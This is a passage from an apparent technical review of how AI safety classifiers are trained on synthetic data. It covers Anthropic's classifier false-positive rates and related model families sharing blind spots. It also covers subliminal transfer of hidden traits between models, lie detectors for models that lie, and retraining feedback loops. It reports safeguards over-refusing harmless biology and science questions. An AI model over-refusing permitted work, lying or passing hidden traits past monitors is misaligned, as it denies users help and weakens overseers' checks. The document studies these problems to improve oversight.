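| First-generation design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The rebuilt older design already refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop from 0.38% does not come from the new architecture. Some of it probably comes from the thresholds, which the team set in 2026 to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a much stricter limit than in 2025. The units may also differ, because the older figure is a share of conversations and the newer one is a share of queries. The classifier has many chances to raise a false alarm in a long conversation, which makes the rate per conversation higher.

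The training data may also have improved between the two papers, but no experiment changes only the data. To isolate its effect, Anthropic would have to train the same classifier separately on the 2025 and 2026 datasets, set both versions to the same false-positive rate on the same traffic, and compare their recall.

The gain in robustness is less certain than it appears in the table. At the rebuilt design's rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, 198,000 queries would yield about 3.7 on average, and would yield one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between campaigns, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

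Anthropic's researchers suggest that future work improve the data with automated red teaming, examples that better represent production traffic, and synthetic examples that target the boundary between allowed and forbidden content. These boundary examples would have to avoid the noise that led the 2025 team to drop its "benign" red-teaming examples.

### New rules for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic returned to much broader classifiers when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It said the model's safeguards would sometimes flag harmless requests and would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Flagged requests go to a less capable Claude model, so a user whose harmless request is flagged usually still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

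As with the 2025 system, rates in some subjects were much higher than the average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports an outside test on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted safeguard refusals as failures, which implies that the safeguards intervened on roughly four in ten questions. Many of these interventions followed from Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology at launch.

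In August the company narrowed the biology classifier using the method of the 2025 experiments. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail and asked internal and outside experts for comments. Staff then produced new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

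The launch classifier deliberately blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign, and Anthropic has now decided to allow many of them. Some of the reduction therefore comes from this policy change and some from a classifier that better distinguishes similar requests, so it is not the same as an 85% drop in the false-positive rate. Anthropic does not say how much each contributed.

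The 85% does allow an estimate of the launch classifier's precision. If the new classifier still catches everything it should, the revised rules forbid at most about 15% of the requests flagged at launch. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful research and dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm, but does not report its recall. Anthropic still deliberately blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

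When Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeated the 85% figure for biology and medicine. It added that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The 60% figure also combines changes in policy and accuracy, because Anthropic now allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

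The cybersecurity classifiers follow the design of the Constitutional Classifiers but start from different data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the team took exchanges that break the rules and altered them to resemble the attacks that worried them most. They then repeatedly added attacks written by automated red teamers, a source the 2025 team had left out of its chemical-weapons classifiers. The card does not specify whether people or models wrote the original exchanges.

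To measure false positives, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two earlier Claude models and used a language model to select the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than the classifiers for Claude Opus 5, a less capable model with a smaller safety margin. Real traffic is a better test than synthetic queries, although the result depends on which sessions the grading model classified as defensive. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on the company's test of harmful cybersecurity requests, so that test can no longer show whether new training data improves recall.

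## Generator, labeller and classifier from one model family

Anthropic screens Claude with classifiers built from Claude models, and a Claude model probably writes their training text too. Other developers, such as the Qwen team, also use related models to label the examples. Using related models could cause three problems, even within a single round of training. The generator's text could give the classifier traits that no reader would notice in the text. The labeller could favour text from a related generator. And the models could miss the same harms.

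The main experiments on these effects used lists of numbers, chatbot answers and exam questions. None trained a content-safety classifier, so they apply to safety classifiers only by analogy. A study of lie detectors is more relevant because it trained classifiers on the output of the models they were built from, but lies are not a category of harmful content. The evidence from content safety itself comes from a few smaller studies of how existing models judge harmful material.

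### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In the main experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any text that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" on the numbers. The student developed the same preference for owls. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning.

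In the original experiments, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the teacher and student had to share a base model or behave very similarly. A theorem helps explain why. Suppose both start from the same parameters, and training then moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes with each parameter. One training step towards the teacher's output moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The two movements compare as follows:

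Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. If the student started from other parameters, the two models would have different J, the expression would no longer be a square, and the student's step could point toward or away from the teacher's.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees the direction of only the student's first update. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adds that such proofs usually treat the teacher's training as a single step, though real training takes many. In that paper's experiment, the teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the student learned only to copy unrelated outputs of the teacher on artificial inputs. The student then recognised digits much better than chance, but only if it had started from the same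 parameters as the teacher.

Later work with language models shows that a shared starting point matters a great deal but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal. The table shows how many students preferred the animal more than every control student did, and how much the preference typically rose among them. All the models are 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia.

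| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

When students instead learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

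The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that had been told to love wolves. At one setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The effect vanished when they trained all the model's parameters instead of a small LoRA add-on, though Tang and colleagues did observe it when training all parameters.

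Ordinary prose can also carry a model's traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased text faithfully, and student models trained on the paraphrases acquired the same preference. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points with unrelated text and by 18.1 points with text that contradicted it. Checking the paraphrases' content would not catch this, which matters for pipelines that paraphrase their examples, as Anthropic's does.

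A classifier is a less likely recipient than these students, which all learned to imitate the teacher's output, because most classifiers learn only to predict a label for the text. Anthropic's 2025 answer classifier is a partial exception because it was also trained to predict the text itself.

Labels can carry traits too, though more weakly. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen model write number lists. A second copy of the model, told to love a particular animal, chose between the lists. Training the first copy on these choices generally raised its preference for that animal, and training it on the reversed choices lowered that preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student model using only a judge model's scores for the student's own output. They detected a small shift in 17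 of 46 valid settings when the judge and student shared a base model, and none when the judge came from another family.

Leniency towards one kind of abuse would harm a safety classifier, whereas a preference for owls would not. Kim and Choi found that a judge's preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers could also pass to the student, which suggests that safety-relevant traits can spread this way. A developer can weaken the effect by building the classifier from a model with different initial weights, which any model of a different size has. Anthropic's comparison of three starting points did not test this, because all three were versions of the same Haiku model.

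### Judges that favour their own students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a model favours students trained on its own text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. Pairs of students then answered test questions, and the models that had written the training data chose the better answer.

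A high win rate alone would not reveal bias, since one student may simply be better. The team therefore compared the win rates that the same student received from two judges. For students *i* and *j*, trained by models *i* and *j*, the preference leakage score is

score = ½ × [(W*ᵢᵢ* − A*ᵢ*) / A*ᵢ* + (W*ⱼⱼ* − A*ⱼ*) / A*ⱼ*]

W*ᵢᵢ* is student *i*'s win rate when its own teacher judges, and A*ᵢ* is the average of that rate and its win rate under the other judge. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If A*ᵢ* were 50% for both students, that score would correspond to a win rate of about 62% under a student's own teacher and 38% under the other judge.

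The score was also high for the Llama and Gemini pair (16.4%) but almost zero for GPT-4o and Llama (−0.1%), and the Qwen students showed the same pattern. Both high scores involve Gemini. The formula doesn't distinguish between each judge favouring its own student and Gemini having unusual preferences that its student has learned. GPT-4o and Llama may prefer similar answers.

The team then varied the relationship between judge and generator for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

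| Relationship | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge and generator are the same model | 23.6% |
| Generator learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo judging for GPT-4o | 2.8% |

Bias seems to fade with distance, but the older judges were also weaker. A judge that chooses more randomly pushes every win rate towards 50%, which lowers the score even if its bias stays the same.

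When the models only chose between the student's answers instead of writing its training text, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%, so much of the bias seems to come from the text. Li and colleagues found that the judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, although a small BERT classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. In a later run, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. A judge can apparently favour a familiar style without being able to identify its source.

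As a labeller, such a judge might treat familiar, well-written text as harmless. It would then label some harmful answers from a related model "harmless", and the classifier would learn to let them through. But favouring an answer is different from labelling it safe. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that all eight judges favoured their own model's medical answers, by 1.22 ranks on average in one test. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to report fewer unsafe answers from their own model family.

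*MHSafeEval* (2026) also reports no sign of family bias in judgements of harmful mental-health advice. Its GPT and Gemini judges agreed about equally often on GPT-3.5's answers (60.3%) and Gemini's (61.9%). This is weaker evidence, because an agreement rate does not show which judge was more lenient. The judges also disagreed on about four answers in ten, which is a much larger source of label noise than any family bias visible here.

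Some apparent favouritism may not be bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed differences in style by having models select from existing stories instead of writing their own. Most judges still gave their own selections higher scores, but the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge.

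### When generator and classifier miss the same harms

Suppose a generator never writes 10% of the harms that a policy covers, and a classifier misses 10% of them. If the gaps are independent, both models miss only 1% of the harms (10% × 10%), but if the gaps coincide, both miss the same 10%. The overlap also distorts testing, because a test set written by the generator omits the harms that the generator never writes, as the last column shows.

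| Overlap | Missed by both | True recall | Recall on the generator's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 90% | 90% |
| Half of each model's gaps | 5% | 90% | 94% |
| Complete | 10% | 90% | 100% |

Adding a labeller that also misses 10% of harms would reduce the share that escapes all three to 0.1% if their errors were independent, but the share would still be 10% if their errors coincided.

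A classifier gets no examples of the harms its generator leaves out, so it can recognise them only from what it already knows or from other data. If both models come from the same family, the classifier may lack the same knowledge as the generator. An unrelated generator can also leave out harms, so using one does not guarantee that the classifier's gaps are independent of the generator's.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on many questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the team subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

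similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they agree completely. For yes-or-no decisions, the three rows of the table above correspond to 0, 0.44 and 1. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

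In one study, nine models judged the answers of 39 models to exam questions without seeing the solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

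Another experiment more closely resembles a labeller training a classifier. Small models labelled data for 15 language tasks, and larger models trained on the labels. The larger models improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the labeller's. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. A labeller with different weaknesses can correct some of the student's errors that a similar labeller would tend to confirm. Goel and colleagues caution that these correlations don't establish that similarity causes the smaller gains.

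Using another company's model as the generator or labeller may help less than expected. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another. Coming from the same company was associated with increases of only 6.6 and 2.2 percentage points, so most of the overlap was common to models in general.

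Models from different families also miss some of the same harmful content in moderation tasks. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) tested models on videos whose harm lies in how their parts combine. On one set of real videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 32.8% of the harmful ones, Qwen3.5-27B 17.2% and GPT-5.4 12.5%. These rates add up to 62.5%, so all three models missed at least 37.5% of the harmful videos. A developer who replaced a GPT labeller with a Qwen one would still get wrong labels for most of them.

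On more ordinary content, models can make opposite mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. Some of this difference might disappear with other thresholds. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that two trained safety classifiers, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard disagreed with them more often, but its categories follow Meta's own policy, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error. Developers can't infer from the models' names how much their errors overlap, so they have to measure it on their own policy.

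### Lie detectors built from the models that lied

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used the same models as generators and classifiers in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. The team started from the possibility that earlier lie detectors had failed because they learned from lies unlike the ones models themselves tell, so it collected lies from open models and fine-tuned the same models to detect them.

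The team looked for lies by asking a model a question neutrally, then asking it again under pressure, for example with instructions to protect a company's reputation. If the second answer contradicted the first, it was a candidate lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates and changed about a quarter of the labels. The dataset covered 12 settings, including false statements of fact, feigned inability and agreement with a user's mistake.

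For the main test, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half the types of lie, with equal numbers of lies and truthful answers. Each example was a transcript followed by a question such as "Did you lie?" On the types seen in training, AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out types, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model that had not been fine-tuned. Neither more training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

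The detectors seem to have learned what each kind of lie looks like. Training on false denials that the model could draw pictures with text characters helped the detector recognise deliberately bad chess, which is also a feigned inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. A content classifier could likewise learn the standard forms of the harms its generator produces and miss a new one. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that their result may extend to other safety classifiers, but they did not test any.

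The study shows that training on a model's own output is not enough to make a detector generalize. It doesn't show that using the same model family caused the failure, because the team did not train a detector from another family on the same examples. A detector from the same family might be at a disadvantage, because if a model can't tell why it gave an answer, a copy of it has no better access to the reason. Consistent with this, untrained models judged transcripts better when asked about another AI than when asked about themselves. Noisy labels could also explain the failure, since the review changed 46% of the labels for one type of lie.

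### The case for a related generator

A generator related to the screened model still has the advantage of matching the style of the answers to be screened, even if the classifier comes from a different family. A developer could have the screened model write the answers, build the classifier from another company's model, and use people or a third model as labellers. That would keep the match in style while reducing the risk of shared blind spots, though not removing it.

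*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) made a similar comparison, but for training a chatbot to resist attacks. Models trained on their own generated data resisted attacks better, and were more useful, than models trained on data from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Replacing only some of the self-generated documents with Claude's made little difference. A stronger outside generator is therefore not always better, but this may not apply to classifiers, because they only have to judge text, while a chatbot learns to write in the style of its training data.

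### A direct test

To compare related and outside generators for a safety classifier, researchers would have to vary the generator and the classifier's starting model separately. Suppose the screened model belongs to family A. One generator from family A and one from family B, neither trained to refuse, would write examples from the same policy and prompts, and people would label all the examples. Researchers would then train two classifiers on each generator's set, one built from an A model and one from a B model of similar ability. The recall figures in this table are invented.

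| Training text | Classifier from A | Classifier from B |
|---|---|---|
| Written by A | 88% | 93% |
| Written by B | 90% | 87% |

If matching the screened model's style helps, A's text should give higher average recall than B's, as it does here (90.5% against 88.5%). If using the same family for generator and classifier hurts, A's text should help the A classifier less than the B classifier. In the example, switching from B's text to A's lowers recall by 2 points for the A classifier and raises it by 6 for the B classifier. The best choice would be text from the screened model's family and a classifier from another family. Comparing the two generators on a single classifier could not separate these effects.

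To isolate the labeller's influence, the researchers would keep the same texts and replace the human labels with labels from a model in family A, then with labels from a model in family B. They should not add examples of the kinds of harm that one generator leaves out, because those gaps are part of what they want to measure.

The test items should be real answers from the screened model, found and labelled by people, since a model from either family could leave out the cases it fails to recognise. Each classifier's threshold should give the same false-positive rate on the same production traffic. The researchers would also have to repeat each training run, so that they don't mistake random variation for an effect of a shared model family.

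The test set would have to be fairly large. Suppose one classifier has 95% recall and another 90%, with 7% of harmful items caught only by the first and 2% only by the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, you would need about 280 harmful items. Detecting an equally large effect of kinship takes roughly twice as many, because it is a difference between two differences. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) changed the generator of a safety test on 51 scenarios, and even a shift of 11 percentage points in one model's result was not statistically significant.

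## Repeated rounds of generating data, filtering outputs and retraining

Blind spots that a generator and a classifier share can grow when a developer repeats the process, because each classifier helps to select the data for the next one. The loop has four steps:

1. The classifier blocks some of the screened model's outputs and lets the rest through.
2. The service logs both groups. Reviewers may check the few blocked items, while the developer treats everything else as harmless.
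3. The classifier's decisions may also change the generator. The developer can remove flagged text from its training data, or use the classifier to guide it as it draws, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3.
4. The logs and the generator supply the next training set, and the developer trains a new classifier on it.

A harmful output that slips through in step 1 can therefore return in step 4 as a missing example or a wrong label.

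### Two kinds of harm

Suppose 80% of real harmful items are of kind A, such as explicit requests, and 20% are of kind B, such as requests in coded language. The classifier catches 95% of A and 30% of B.

| Per 1,000 harmful items | Kind A | Kind B | Total | Share that is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Caught | 760 | 60 | 820 | 7% |
| Missed | 40 | 140 | 180 | 78% |

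True recall is 82%. If the generator writes only kind A, a synthetic test will show 95%, however many examples it contains.

A developer who uses caught items as examples in the generator's prompts gives it a set in which only 7% are B. If the generator copies that mix, and the developer filters its output with the same classifier before choosing the next examples, B shrinks again. Each pass multiplies the ratio of B to A by 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32:

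ratio of B to A after *n* passes = (20/80) × 0.32ⁿ

B's share falls from 20% to 7.3%, then 2.4%, then 0.8%. OpenAI did one round of this kind when it used an earlier classifier's scores to choose racy pictures for pasting. The decline stops if the developer draws the examples from new traffic each round. Users keep sending B, so its share of the caught items stays at 7% unless the classifier's recall on B changes.

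Examples taken from missed items have the opposite effect, since 78% of those items are B. If retraining on them raised recall on B to 80% and left A at 95%, total recall would be 92%. The remaining misses would then be half A and half B, so the next round would emphasize B less. But someone has to find these misses in real traffic, because a search among generated texts, like Apple's, can't find them if the generator never produces B.

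### Classifiers retrained on their own labels

Using the logs as labels can do more damage than using them as examples. In the two-kind case, the logs mark 60 of the 200 B items as harmful and 140 as harmless. If the next classifier can't tell the two groups apart, it learns to score every B item 0.30. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags none of them, and recall on B drops from 30% to zero in one round. The logs show no error because their labels came from the old classifier.

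If humans correctly labeled a random share *h* of the B items, the learned score would rise to *h* + 0.30(1 − *h*), which passes 0.5 once *h* exceeds about 29%. The required share would be higher if some harmless texts resembled B.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied classifiers that learn partly from their own labels. In each round, *m* human-labelled items and *k* model-labelled ones join the training set. The researchers track a bias, meaning the gap between how often a label is correct and how often the model assigns it. If one round of training adds a bias of at most δ, and δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, they prove that

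total bias ≤ δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*

The limit is 2δ when people provide half of the new labels and 5δ when they provide a fifth, regardless of the number of rounds.

They tested this on two image tasks, one of which used small pictures, half of them of dogs. The share of pictures labelled "dog" rose by 0.8 percentage points when a model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 when it supplied half. Overall accuracy improved in both cases because the training set grew tenfold over 90 rounds, so a developer watching only accuracy would have seen no problem.

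The other task was to label photographs of activities, including the gender of the people in them. In the categories the researchers tracked, about 70% of the people were labelled female, but the first model already chose "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when it supplied half. Here δ is at least 20 points, so even the 2δ limit allows the share to reach 100%. Human labels slowed the increase in bias only slightly. Kind B is closer to this case because the classifier misses 70% of it at the start.

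The theorem also assumes that the human-labelled items are a random sample of all items. If people label only what the classifier blocked, they can correct its false alarms, but they never see the other 140 B items.

Retraining on model labels can also change which features a predictor uses. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) found that, on a real regression dataset, the selected features drifted away from those that would have been selected using real labels, and prediction error rose. A safety classifier might similarly come to rely on words common in A and ignore the signs of B.

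### Generators retrained on their own output

Most research on recursive training concerns generators. Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality or variety when generators learn from earlier generators' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, explain why rare cases go first. If a kind makes up a share *q* of a generator's output, and the next generator learns from *M* random samples, the chance that none of the samples is of that kind is

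(1 − *q*)ᴹ

After two passes in the example above, B's share was 2.4%. A developer who then draws 50 examples has about a 30% chance of drawing no B. If B is missing, a generator that learns only from these examples cannot recover it.

This loss can happen without a biased filter. Even if each generation learned perfectly from a finite sample of the previous generation's outputs, chance alone would eventually leave only one kind. The probability that a given kind is the one left equals its original share, so B, which started at 20%, would disappear in 80% of such loops. Filtering with a classifier that favours A makes B much more likely to disappear.

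Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on text generated by the one before. Later versions produced more of the text that was likely under the original model, along with some that the original would almost never have produced. When a random 10% of the original data was kept in each round, the models degraded only slightly, although those runs also trained for twice as long. The team generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. Taori and Hashimoto found that beam search amplified repetition far more than random sampling did, so using beam search may have sped up the collapse.

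Those experiments discarded most or all of the old data in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping everything, real and synthetic. For linear regression, with E as the error after training on real data alone, the expected error after *n* rounds is

replacing old data: E × *n*

keeping all data: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), which never exceeds 1.65E

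In the second case, the batch added in round *i* makes up 1/*i* of the data, so its noise adds E/*i*² to the squared error. After ten rounds, the squared error is about 1.55E, compared with 10E in the first case.

Small language models and a generator of molecular structures showed the same contrast. For a face generator, keeping all the data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. This kind of loss is a concern for safety developers because average error can stay low while a rare form of harm disappears from the examples.

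New real data can shrink the error towards zero, not just limit it. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses a simple bell-curve model that keeps all its data and adds a batch of real and generated items each round. With any fixed share of real data, however small, the estimates eventually converge on the truth, even if nobody marks which items are real. If generated items make up less than half of each batch, the estimated mean converges at the best possible rate. Beyond half, convergence slows, and it becomes arbitrarily slow as the generated share approaches 100%. A developer who retrains only a few times a year might never see the benefit.

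*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), it proves that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. However, the results use different standards. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, so a model whose error only stops falling has not collapsed by that definition.

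Counting examples by category may not reveal the loss of typical examples within a rare category. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly retrained an image generator on clothing pictures in which bags were the rare class. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise added between rounds had pushed other items across the classifier's boundary into the bag category and scattered the real bags. A safety team could likewise see a steady number of "coded requests" in its data while the realistic ones disappeared.

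### When filtering helps and when it harms

Developers filter synthetic examples to remove wrong labels, but a filter can also remove correctly labelled examples of one kind. Suppose a generator is meant to write 1,000 harmful texts, but produces 640 harmful texts of type A, 160 of type B and 200 harmless texts. The developer keeps only the texts that the current classifier flags, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the harmless texts.

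| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 640 | 608 |
| Kind B | 160 | 48 |
| Harmless, wrongly labelled | 200 | 10 |
| Share of wrong labels | 20% | 1.5% |
| B's share of harmful texts | 20% | 7.3% |

The benefit comes almost entirely in the first round, because few wrong labels remain after it. Further rounds continue to remove B.

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) presents a theory of filtering for classifiers. It represents the truth, the labeller and the judge that filters the examples as three directions in space. The labeller's error rate is its angle from the truth divided by 180 degrees, so a labeller that is wrong 10% of the time is 18 degrees off. The judge can keep hard examples, which lie close to its decision boundary, or easy ones, which lie far from it.

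They prove that with plenty of data and a nearly perfect judge, it is best to keep the hard examples if the labeller is also nearly perfect, and the easy ones otherwise. A faulty labeller makes most of its mistakes near the boundary, so many of the hard examples have wrong labels. Searches for classifier errors had the same problem.

This rule doesn't cover a poor judge, although the theory includes a more complicated formula for the error in that case. In simulations with different amounts of filtering for hard examples, discarding data reduced error only when the labeller was strong and data was abundant. Otherwise, keeping all the data was best.

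The team then had an image classifier label real photographs and judge their difficulty. Keeping easy photographs worked better when the classifier was trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it was trained on 1.2 million. Over repeated rounds, training on all the labels reduced accuracy, while training on hard examples with valid labels kept it stable. This supports filtering with a strong judge, but the experiment did not test a judge that could not recognize one kind of image.

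Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse what an imperfect judge does over many rounds. In their regression model, the judge accepts a synthetic item if it is close enough to what the judge expects. Call the model's estimate after *k* rounds θₖ and the judge's own belief θ_c. Apart from sampling noise, the squared distance between them obeys

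‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ *r*²ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ_c‖²

where *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.9, at most 12% of the squared distance remains after ten rounds. The model moves towards the judge's belief, whether or not that belief is true. A stricter judge gets it there faster but doesn't change where it ends up. Early rounds can still improve the model if it starts further from the truth than the judge.

Yi and colleagues saw early gains of this kind with a handwritten-digit generator trained on only 500 real images. In each round they kept the 10% of its images that a judge rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, its FID, a measure of distance from real images, was 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000. However, the judge had been trained on those 60,000 images, so its selections gave the generator some information from them. Judges trained on fewer images gave smaller gains, and weak ones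 sometimes made the generator worse. The judge also tended to reject digits that were harder to generate, and repeated filtering of this sort can remove such examples from the data entirely.

Keeping old data does not prevent model collapse when the judge that selects synthetic data is biased. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider a hospital or bank that can compare synthetic data only with its own records. Their model keeps all its data, but each round adds only the generated items closest to the judge's target. They prove that variety shrinks to zero because the original real data becomes a shrinking share of the total. They propose combining reference information from several institutions without sharing the records themselves.

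### A classifier that changes its own traffic

The mix of A and B has stayed fixed so far, but it can change because attackers notice what a service blocks. If enough of them switch to coded language that B rises from 20% to 50% of harmful items, recall falls from 82% to 62.5% even though the classifier is the same.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models that change the data they will meet. They write D(θ) for the data that arrive when a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining then follows the rule

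θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it has the lowest possible loss on the data that its own use produces. It need not be the optimal model, which is the one with the lowest loss when each candidate is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

Their example is a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. A feature *x* is either +1 or −1, the model predicts a chance of ½ + θ*x*, and the true chance is ½ + μ*x* + εθ*x*, where ε is how strongly the prediction influences the coin. Retraining gives θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and θ starts at 0.2, θ moves to 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25. The optimal θ is about 0.33, which misstates the chance slightly but makes the coin more predictable, lowering the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

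A safety classifier can settle at a much worse point. Suppose it catches most attacks of type A but few of type B, and the developer uses its decisions as labels for retraining. Retraining may then produce the same classifier indefinitely while attackers keep using B. The theory assumes that the true outcomes become known, as when a bank learns which borrowers defaulted. When a safety classifier misses a harmful answer, there is usually no later record of the error, so the classifier is stable only with respect to the wrong labels in the logs.

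Retraining may also fail to settle. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for reaching a unique stable point:

ε < γ/β

In the general theory, ε measures how much the data change when the model changes. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ in every direction, and β limits how abruptly its slope can change. Neural networks generally don't meet the condition on γ, so the theorem gives no guarantee for most safety classifiers. A developer who retrains only on recent attacks could train the classifier on attack B, see attackers return to attack A, and then have to train it on A again.

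Keeping old attacks in the training set should make such cycles less likely. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining with data from earlier rounds can reach a stable point in a broader class of problems. This result is about predictors, while similar advice from Gerstgrasser and colleagues is mainly about generators.

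### Audits, outside labels and fixed tests

A random audit of unflagged traffic can find harm that the classifier misses and the generator does not produce. Once labeled by humans, the audited sample would also be closer to the random sample that Taori and Hashimoto's theorem requires. This support for auditing is theoretical, since their experiments did not include an audit of a safety classifier.

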